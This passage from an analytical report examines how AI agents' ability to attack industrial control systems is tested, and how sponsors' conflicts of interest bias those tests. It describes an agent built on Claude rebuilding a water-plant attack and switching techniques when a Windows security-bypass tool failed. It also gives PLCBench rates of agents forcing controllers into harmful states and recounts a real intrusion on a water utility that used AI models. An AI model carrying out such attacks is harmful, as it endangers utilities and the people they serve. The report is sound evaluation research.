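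The PNNL team built an agent called ALOHA around Claude. A person describes the attack in plain English, and the agent plans the steps, carries them out and corrects its own errors, using tools the researchers wrote in advance. The attack on the water plant had more than 100 steps. PNNL estimates that the agent rebuilt it in three hours instead of several weeks.

Anthropic supplied the model, and PNNL supplied the agent, the specialists and the plant, which it runs for CISA. PNNL also paid for the research. Anthropic writes that neither side could have done the work alone. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, said that such collaboration feeds into the company's safety processes. Neither organisation names a vendor or a waterworks as a partner. Because PNNL already had a plant, Anthropic probably avoided most of the negotiation over licences, liability and confidentiality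 that borrowing one would have required.

The three-hour figure shows how much faster defenders can work, but it is a poor guide to how well Claude can attack a plant by itself. The agent started from a description of the attack, whereas the agents in PLCBench had to find their own way to the harmful state. PNNL and Anthropic give neither the number of runs nor a success rate. The "weeks" are an estimate of how long the job usually takes, not the time a second team needed for the same attack. Anthropic says the three hours were spent rebuilding the attack, while PNNL says they were spent defending the plant against it.

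In one run, a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, so Claude found and used another known technique. Anthropic expects models to become more resourceful in this way. But this happened on an ordinary Windows computer, so it doesn't show that the model understood the water treatment process.

The experiment is more relevant to whether a model helps novices carry out sophisticated attacks, one of the two thresholds in most developers' safety policies. Specialists ran the experiment, so a better test would give the same written description to novices, some with the agent and some without, and count how many got the simulated plant into a harmful state. It would also need a newer model, since Sonnet 4 is far behind the current ones.

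### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. According to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026), the first participants were mainly large technology companies and security firms, such as Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

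Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reported in May that companies supplying control equipment and services resented being left out, and that they and their industry groups were pressing for access. One person familiar with the talks said that those choosing the first partners "weren't thinking in those terms". Several organisations, including American Water, a large US utility, had met the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to discuss Mythos and the wider threat. The article's sources for these discussions were all anonymous, so it is hard to judge how widespread the annoyance was. The companies had good reason to worry, though, because hackers backed by Iran had been disrupting Rockwell equipment in US plants.

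The complaints suggest that AI developers have more bargaining power than their trouble borrowing PLCs would imply. Industrial companies were asking for a model that could help someone attack their own products. Anthropic could have asked them to lend equipment for a capability test in return, but there is no public sign that it did. It may have had good reasons not to, since negotiating a loan would have delayed repairs and a utility that feared an attack might have felt forced to agree.

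On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power and water among the new industries and describes many of the new partners as vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got access to the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new partners, so outsiders cannot tell how many make controllers or run plants.

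By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This total shows that the model is useful, but it does not measure the model's ability. Suppose a model finds 20 of the 100 flaws in one vendor's software and five of the 10 in another's. The first count is higher, but the model has found only a fifth of the flaws in the first product and half of those in the second. Nobody knows how many flaws real products contain, so these rates cannot be calculated for them.

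A vendor could avoid this problem by testing the model on flaws that the vendor has repaired without publishing the details, since the model could not have read about them in public sources during training. The vendor could give the model the old version of the software and count how many of those flaws it finds.

Anthropic has published more about open-source software. Capacity reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects and that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Independent reviewers checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed over 90 per cent of them. This is a good sign that the model's warnings are usually right, but it doesn't show how many flaws the model missed. Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar figure for control software.

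### Dragos, Nozomi and Hitachi

Two OT security companies joined Glasswing and promised to share what they learned. Dragos uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own products, and expects the work to show how leading models perform against the kinds of software used in industrial plants. Dragos sells a monitoring platform, so its results will apply more to that type of software than to PLC firmware. Tarre reported in *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (July 2026) that Nozomi Networks would search for flaws in OT systems and contribute research insights to Anthropic.

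Hitachi has published the fullest account of any industrial partner. Hitachi (2026) announced on 5 June that its security centre would use the model on software the company builds for infrastructure, including energy systems. Hitachi (2026) reported on 28 July that the group had tried it on more than 100 use cases. One was threat modelling, in which specialists work out how someone could attack a system. With the model, this took a few hours instead of several weeks for programs with millions of lines of code. The model also wrote exploits and test code to check whether a suspected flaw was real, so Hitachi's developers spent much less time on false alarms.

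Those exploits are the part of Hitachi's work closest to a capability test. Hitachi wrote that the model had found potentially severe flaws that existing tools had missed, but it did not say how many or name a product. It also did not report how many exploits the model attempted, how many worked, or whether they ran on a physical device or only on an ordinary computer. The model had the source code, which an outside attacker usually lacks, so a high success rate would have overstated the danger from outsiders, though it would still have been useful for comparing models.

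Hitachi could make such a comparison itself. In June Hitachi (2026) also announced plans to use OpenAI's models for cyber security, again starting with its own systems. If it gave both developers' models the same old version of a program, with the same time and tools, it could measure any difference between them. Few outside evaluators could do this, because they don't have the code.

Hitachi's July announcement contains nothing customers can act on, unlike the public advisory on the flaw that CyTRICS found in Hitachi's relays. But the announcement shows other vendors that a large manufacturer trusts an AI model with its source code, which may make them more willing to do the same.

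### The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

Anthropic (2026) announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October. The programme gives companies that protect industrial plants access to Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that its earlier programme, Glasswing, had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Flaws had become easier to find, but verifying and repairing them was still slow.

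*Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists the eleven founding partners. Four are consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), and five are security companies (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks). The other two, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, make industrial equipment. None of the eleven is a utility. The partners are to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems, so waterworks and power companies will mostly take part as customers.

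The benefit to Anthropic is less clear. Constantin reports that Hitachi will join working groups and share its expertise in operational technology. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes Anthropic's plan to start with a small group of providers and learn which strategies work best. The company should learn from this how its models perform in industrial settings, but it has not announced a plan to publish success rates.

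Rockwell is the most interesting partner for a capability test because it can itself approve connecting an AI agent to its automation interface. It also takes part in CyTRICS. Neither Rockwell nor Anthropic appears to have announced a loan of controllers for testing Claude.

Sabin points out that Anthropic has not specified who will pay for the computing or whether partners get the models free. A small waterworks might have to pay for both a consultant and the model the consultant uses. Sabin also notes that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting a utility's service.

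Testing fixes safely requires much of the same equipment as testing what an AI agent can do. Before a waterworks changes the program in a working PLC, its engineers would want to try the change on a spare PLC connected to a simulation of the plant. If the partners build such a copy of the plant's system, an evaluator could later use it to test whether an agent can cause a spill or stop the pumps. The waterworks would have to agree to this separately, since it would have allowed the copy only for testing fixes.

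Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source software on the same day, but its terms would be poorly suited to a plant. The service sends its reports to programmers without human review, and Constantin adds that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000. Programmers can easily discard a mistaken report, but changing a plant's control program in error could interrupt a town's water supply.

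Anthropic has also offered models and technical support directly to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators, Johnson reports, for uses that include scanning code and simulating attacks. Simulated attacks on an operator's systems could produce the missing evidence, but Anthropic has published no success rates from them. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a related offer of usage credits to state and local governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, so the full $15 million would cover only 150 of them at the maximum amount.

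### OpenAI's $1 billion offer

OpenAI deals with utilities more directly. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for organisations that cannot afford large security teams. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists water systems and grid operators among the first intended recipients and sets a target of using up the subsidy within six months. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns public bodies about cyber threats, is to train staff at water systems and in local government.

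Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility can't spend it on a spare controller or an extra engineer. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* says many of these organisations also need more people who understand how to protect physical systems. For example, if a model suggests a change to a pump's control program, someone still has to know what that pump does for the town.

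After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with model access and technical help. OpenAI reports that teams used this support to review code and system configurations, develop patches and confirm that they worked while the water systems kept running. It does not name the utilities or give the number of flaws.

This is the clearest sign so far that some asset owners will let an outside company's model examine details of a working system. These owners did so after an attack, when the benefit was immediate and the files were already at risk. A capability test would require an owner to share similar details when there is no emergency, mainly for the benefit of others. NERC's rules would also make such sharing harder for an electric utility.

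OpenAI has built up the contacts for such a test. Participants in its second meeting with utilities, held that week, came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together served more than half the US population. OpenAI wanted to learn from their work and help them secure their systems. An evaluator could use a meeting like this to ask utilities how large the gap usually is between a plant's protective limits and the point where harm begins, which could not be determined from PLCBench. Utilities could answer anonymously and without handing over any drawings.

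### Stormbreaker and the government's part

Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that US officials had urged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the new models meant for the energy industry. An executive order of 2 June set up a channel for infrastructure operators, AI companies and the government to coordinate repairs. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses leading models, including Mythos, to tell defenders about threats and remedies. It helps get flaws fixed but does not test the models.

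On 16 July 2026, the Department of Energy introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed launched in April to evaluate AI that supports grid planning and operation (Department of Energy, 2026). Utilities, grid operators and energy technology companies can ask to take part. They can use Stormbreaker to study how well a model defends a system and how an attacker might use the model.

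One of its two methods, configuration transfer, changes one part of the test at a time. An evaluator could keep the same model, instructions and simulated substation but give the agent better tools. If the success rate rises, the tools are the likely cause. Keppler and colleagues did something similar when they added specialised tools in CritBench.

The other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the model fails. In the waterworks with one tank, an agent might first try to cause an overflow with no protection in place. The evaluator could then add a protective limit, a separate safety system and finally an operator who reacts to alarms. If the agent fails only once the operator is added, the evaluator has learned that the operator is the safeguard that matters most against that model. The method would also keep a test hard enough for the strongest models, whereas PLCBench's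 processes may soon be too easy for them.

A utility's help would be valuable here because its engineers know which safeguards their plants have. An evaluator working alone might add difficulties that no real plant has. In its announcement, the department did not report any results or specify whether the testbed includes physical controllers or whether any vendor has lent equipment.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which also tests equipment for CyTRICS, runs the AMARANTH project with industry partners. The setting is similar, but the purpose is to find out whether AI systems for the grid are reliable. A model that gives a grid operator bad advice is a real danger, but testing for this doesn't show whether the same model could break into a substation.

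### The missing test

| Programme | What partners receive | What they contribute | What is public | Does it measure attack capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNNL experiment | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agent, specialists and a model plant | A time estimate and one anecdote | Only the speed of rebuilding a described attack |
| Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview and usage credits | Their own code, findings and research insights | Total flaws found; Hitachi's time savings | No |
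| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Models, engineers and threat research | Industrial expertise and links to plants | The partners and the aims | No |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Subsidised models, training and support | Staff time; code and configurations to review | The budget and figures on participation | No |
| Stormbreaker | Use of a testbed | Not stated publicly | The methods | It is designed to, but has no published results |

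As of early December 2026, none of these programmes has published a capability test that used equipment lent by a vendor or data from a working plant, and no one else seems to have done so. Companies may have run such tests privately. AI developers, and utilities even more so, have reason to keep detailed accounts of successful attacks to themselves.

Some of the evidence from working utilities comes from a criminal attack rather than a test. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility in Mexico, part of a larger campaign against government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to do core parts of the work, and used AI to identify and target the utility's industrial systems. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos helped investigate.

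A case like this proves that attackers want such help, which no laboratory test can do. But it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many other attackers tried the same thing and gave up. Investigators also can't rerun the attack with a newer model or without AI to see what difference the model made.

The partners in Anthropic's October programme have most of what a proper test needs. Rockwell makes the controllers and can waive its licence terms, Booz Allen has an isolated laboratory with physical equipment, and Anthropic can relax its models' safeguards. They would still need a utility to supply a realistic plant configuration. They would also need an outside evaluator to design and score the test, because all three companies have a commercial interest in the result.

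## Conflicts of interest and how to limit them

A commercial interest can shape a capability test without any cheating, because designing a test involves many reasonable choices that move the score.

### Who gains from which result

| Party | What it gains if the AI agent usually fails | What it gains if the agent usually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sales of the tested controller | Sales of newer controllers to replace old ones |
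| System integrator | A defence of its own programming | Repair and upgrade work |
| OT security company | Little, unless the test included its product | Demand for monitoring and advice |
| AI developer | A case for releasing the model with fewer safeguards | Demand for its defensive services |
| Asset owner | Reassurance for its regulator and customers | A case for more security funding |
| Evaluator | Partners that are willing to lend again | Attention and further grants |

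A vendor will usually prefer a low success rate, and a security company will usually prefer a high one. The other parties' preferences depend on the circumstances. A waterworks, for example, may want a high rate for the whole industry but a low one for its own plant.

The partners in a test may all want the same result, so their interests do not reliably cancel out. If a vendor lends a PLC to a developer that is about to release a model, both gain from a low score, and neither has much reason to ask whether the target was too hard. A developer that offers defensive services and a company that sells monitoring both gain from a high score. Anthropic and Dragos, which already work together in Project Glasswing, are one such pair, though there is no sign that either has slanted a result.

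The evaluator also depends on its partners. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator testing AI attacks on industrial systems may need the equipment vendor's goodwill as well as the AI developer's. Kalkar and colleagues themselves work for organisations that would benefit from more demand for independent evaluation.

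### Choosing the target

PLCBench shows how much the choice of controller can change a score. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 12 times on each of their four PLCs, with the same instructions and the same four processes.

| Controller | GPT 5.5 | All five models |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300 | 12 of 12 (100%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Schneider M241 | 11 of 12 (92%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Beckhoff CX2030 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
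| Mitsubishi R08CPU | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| All four | 38 of 48 (79%) | 75 of 240 (31%) |

If a partner had lent only the Siemens controller, the evaluator would have reported that GPT 5.5 always succeeded, whereas with only the Mitsubishi it would have reported a success rate of 50 per cent. Both reports would have been accurate, but the rate across all four controllers was 79 per cent. Twelve runs is also a small sample, so even if the runs were fully independent, the true rate on the Mitsubishi could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 per cent.

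The choice of controllers matters even more for some weaker models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded in eight of 24 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers and in none of 24 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. A developer that tested it only on the last two could truthfully say that the model had never caused sustained harm.

A partner can unintentionally bias the choice of test equipment and process. A vendor will probably lend a current product because it has one in stock, while many plants still run controllers that are decades old and have fewer protections. An asset owner may offer a copy of its simplest process because those files are easiest to prepare. On the Siemens and Schneider controllers, the four models other than GPT 5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 runs on the single tank but in only 3 of 24 on the four connected tanks.

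Kalkar and colleagues recommend limiting a finding to the version and conditions tested. An evaluator with one borrowed PLC should therefore report how one AI model performed against that PLC with its particular settings, and should not mention the vendor's other products in the headline.

### Settings, help and the meaning of success

A vendor that configures its own PLC can make it harder to attack than the ones in most plants, and a small change may be enough. In five supplementary runs on the software controller, Zhou and colleagues moved the communication service off its usual network port. Two of the five agents never got a valid reading, whereas all 60 agents in the main runs on that controller got one. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but a vendor could make this change in minutes and might not think to mention it.

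The AI developer has similar influence over the agent. It could get a lower figure by allowing fewer actions or withholding extra process readings, since more actions and extra readings both raised scores in PLCBench. Leaving the model's safeguards on could also lower the score, because Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as a failure.

The definition of success leaves the most room for choice. The following figures all describe the same 240 runs on real PLCs:

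- Agents found the PLC's communication service in 191 runs (80 per cent).
- They changed a value that the process depends on in 137 (57 per cent).
- They held the process in a warning state for five seconds in 115 (48 per cent).
- They held it in the full harmful state for 30 seconds in 75 (31 per cent).

In the single-tank process, the warning state covered any level below 25 or above 75 per cent, and the harmful state began above 85 per cent. A security company could describe the warning state as a disruption of the plant, while a vendor could say that the tank had not overflowed.

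Repeated runs can also be summarised in different ways. The study tested 80 combinations of model, controller and process three times each. Agents succeeded at least once in 38 combinations (48 per cent) but all three times in only 12 (15 per cent). Anyone who wants to call the attacks unreliable can cite the lower figure. The higher figure may matter more if a real attacker can keep trying, though a failed attempt might alert the plant's operators.

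A partner can also change the published figure without altering any scores, by withholding runs. If each of the four vendors had lent its PLC on condition that it could keep bad results private, and Siemens and Schneider had done so, the published success rate for the five models would have been 14 per cent (17 of 120) instead of 31 per cent.

Excluding invalid runs creates a similar opportunity for bias. Zhou and colleagues discard and repeat a run if the test equipment fails, which is necessary because a broken network connection is not evidence about the model. But if a vendor's engineer decides which failures count as broken equipment, the engineer could use a plausible technical reason to discard a run that embarrasses the vendor. In PLCBench, a reviewer can exclude a run for incomplete evidence or faulty equipment but cannot change its score, which a program assigns by fixed rules.

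### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsorship affects results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 per cent of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the manufacturers' studies would.

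The reviewers did not find that the industry's studies used worse methods. Those studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only for the usual signs of poor method would therefore have missed the bias. The conclusions of the industry's studies also agreed with their results less often, so part of the bias probably came from how researchers interpreted the results.

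We cannot infer from the review how large the bias would be in a test of a PLC. Companies may also sponsor more trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce some of the difference even if no trial were slanted. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. But the choices that can favour a drug, such as what to compare it with and which outcome to emphasise, have close equivalents in a capability test.

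### The vendor-paid MITRE test

A closer example comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. In July 2021 its foundation, MITRE Engenuity, released a test of five products that detect attacks on industrial control systems. The products came from Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. The participating vendors paid for the evaluations. The test imitated an attack with Triton, malicious software that had targeted the safety system of a Saudi refinery.

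Industrial Cyber's *MITRE Engenuity analyses five cybersecurity products for ability to handle Triton malware* describes a realistic set-up, with physical PLCs connected to a simulated burner and a control system that an energy-industry integrator had designed. All five products received the same network traffic at the same time. The testers considered vendors' comments on draft results, but also ran the attack methods in a separate laboratory and checked that they had judged all five products consistently.

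*Evaluating the ICS ATT&CK Evaluations* (Peterson, 2021) praised the rigour of the evaluations but called the result a foregone conclusion. The real attack on which the test was based had targeted Schneider equipment, but the test used Rockwell equipment, whose protocol was among those that detection products supported best. MITRE Engenuity had also told the vendors about the scenario in advance. All five products detected the attack, as Peterson had expected. Peterson did not suggest that the vendors asked for the Rockwell equipment, and there may have been good practical reasons to use it.

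MITRE Engenuity did not rank the products. Peterson knew from experience that vendors are reluctant to risk a bad review, so he understood the decision, but he thought it made the results much less useful to asset owners. Without a ranking, each vendor could also publicise the figure that made it look best. Dragos publicised its 63 per cent score for detections that explained what the attacker was doing, the highest of the five. Claroty publicised 90 per cent visibility on the network-based criteria. Peterson notes that Claroty's product monitored only network traffic, so MITRE Engenuity scored it on 50 of the attack's 100 small steps. Its 90 per cent therefore represented 45 steps. The narrower count may have been fair to that kind of product, but a buyer who compared only the percentages could easily have misread them.

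Nobody has shown that the vendors' money changed a score in this test. The stronger criticism is that even a careful, honest test can address a question whose answer suits every sponsor. An evaluator that lets a vendor approve the scenario used to test an AI agent runs the same risk.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI models. Its sponsor was OpenAI, an AI developer whose own models would take the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the benchmark's core, and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50.

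Epoch AI could test any model on the FrontierMath problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the sponsorship. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* describes a general impression among contributors that the problems and answers would stay private. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

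No one has shown that OpenAI trained a model on the problems. But outsiders could not rule it out when o3's score was released, so the arrangement cast doubt on a result that may have been sound. For the 50 reserved problems, OpenAI was to receive the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had.

An evaluator of industrial attacks could keep one simulated process and its control program out of every trial run and use them only for the final score. If the model is closed, this would protect the test only once, because the developer would then have the transcripts. The evaluator would need a new process for the next model unless the contract barred the developer from training on the transcripts.

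### What each remedy fixes and costs

Letting the evaluator choose the target removes the partner's easiest way of influencing the score. The vendor could list every controller it still supports, with rough numbers in use, and the evaluator could pick from the list at random. This prevents deliberate selection but does not make a single controller representative. If the evaluator had drawn one of PLCBench's four PLCs, the rate for GPT 5.5 could have been anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. If it had drawn two, the rate would have been between 63 and 96 per cent. Testing more controllers narrows the range, but the evaluator has to license more engineering software and write more programs, and a vendor may refuse to lend its oldest products.

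Pre-registration means recording the rules of a study before it starts, so that nobody can change them to suit the results. For a capability test, the record should state the harmful goal, the number of actions, the model's version and safeguards, and the grounds for discarding a run. This prevents partners from choosing afterwards between a result of 15 per cent and one of 80 per cent. The record takes little time to write, but it commits the evaluator to rules that may prove unsuitable, for example if the process is too easy. The evaluator can then report the original measure alongside a revised one, clearly labelled as a later addition.

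Publishing the rules early could lead vendors to tune their equipment to the scoring. MITRE also runs a yearly test of security products for office computers and names the attackers beforehand. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that in 2024 some vendors chose settings to match the scoring criteria. Some turned all kinds of harmless activity into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said vendors' claims of 100 per cent probably reflected selective reporting, unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition. To avoid this, an evaluator could fix the PLC's settings first and have a neutral third party hold the scoring rules until the runs are over.

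A guaranteed right to publish stops a partner from suppressing a bad result. The right has to cover the partner's role as well as the scores, because with FrontierMath, Epoch AI could publish the scores but not its partner's role. The contract should also let the evaluator write its own conclusions, because Cochrane found conclusions that did not fit the results. Some vendors will decline to sign on these terms, and AI developers may resist too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies, and that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

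A right to publish is of little use if the partner can stop the test halfway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict access when the findings become worrying. The same kind of agreement would suit a vendor's loan of equipment. It would also benefit the partner, which could specify its security precautions at the start.

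Pooled funding addresses the evaluator's dependence on a single paying client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool than when the audited company paid them. The trial is stronger evidence than Cochrane's comparison because it was an experiment, though auditing factory pollution is very different from testing AI agents.

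*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, into a fund run by an independent non-profit organisation. The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies after a set period. *Outsider Oversight* notes that rotation has a drawback, because an auditor who stays longer learns more about the company. Losing that knowledge would matter in industrial testing, where it takes time to learn how a plant works.

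That much money would buy many PLCs, but it would not secure a waterworks' control program if the operator did not want to share it. A pool also leaves in place any interests its contributors share. If AI developers are the only contributors, they may all prefer tests that lead to light safeguards, even though none of them picks the assessor. Contributions from governments, vendors and utilities would spread the influence but lead to longer arguments over who runs the fund.

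Disclosing ties is the easiest remedy. A report should list who paid, who lent equipment, who set it up, who saw the scoring rules and who commented on the draft. It should also list the evaluator's other business. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture on an evaluation practice, and Constantin lists Accenture among the founding partners of Anthropic's programme to defend infrastructure. If Accenture tested Claude against a power plant, readers should know about both ties. But disclosure does not remove a bias or reveal its size, and a long list of ties may lead readers to dismiss a good test.

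An outside group can catch problems that none of the paperwork reveals, such as a PLC with unusual settings, by buying the same model of PLC, configuring it from public instructions and running the same agent. The original and outside groups would each need about 42 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 50 per cent from one of 79 per cent. Runs on real PLCs in PLCBench averaged half an hour, so 42 would occupy one controller for about 21 hours. Most of the cost would be in buying the equipment, writing the control programs and paying for the model. The outside group could not check anything that depended on a utility's confidential files unless the utility shared those files with it too.

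### Losing access

A vendor or utility can decline to take part if the terms are strict. An evaluator that insists on every safeguard against conflicts of interest may therefore be able to run an independent test only on equipment it can buy, without access to any plant's configuration.

Participation in MITRE's test for office security products fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. MITRE's lists show that 11 of the 19 vendors from 2024 did not return the next year, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. Those three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, who cited the work involved and conceded that his team may have made the test too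 hard. A yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed.

Losing participants affected the results too. In 2024 about two thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack steps, according to Techzine. In 2025, after the weaker ones had left, the average detection rate was almost 100 per cent. A voluntary test can therefore lose both access to products and the ability to distinguish good ones from bad.

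Some vendors may have left because the test was too demanding and others because it had become too promotional, so the withdrawals do not prove that independence was the problem. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, said the tests had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE has since invited vendors to help shape the 2026 test's design, objectives and metrics. This may bring back those that left, but it also gives vendors a say in the choices that most affect their scores.

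New laws will not solve the problem for industrial tests. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large AI developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, and a California law that lets the state designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. By their account, neither law requires a vendor to lend a PLC or a waterworks to share a drawing. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision with the developer.

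An evaluator can accept terms that do not affect the score, such as letting the vendor comment on the draft. It has little reason to compromise on the choice of controller, because it can buy one, but it may have to accept whatever industrial process a utility is willing to share.

A test on a partner's terms can still be informative if the direction of the bias is clear. Suppose a vendor that wants a low score insists on lending only its best-protected PLC, and the agent still succeeds in half of its runs. The AI developer has good reason to add safeguards, because the agent would probably do at least as well against the vendor's other controllers. If the agent fails every time, the test provides very little information about those controllers. If a security company wants a high score and picks an easy target, a failure would be reassuring about the model, but a success could simply reflect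 the choice of target.
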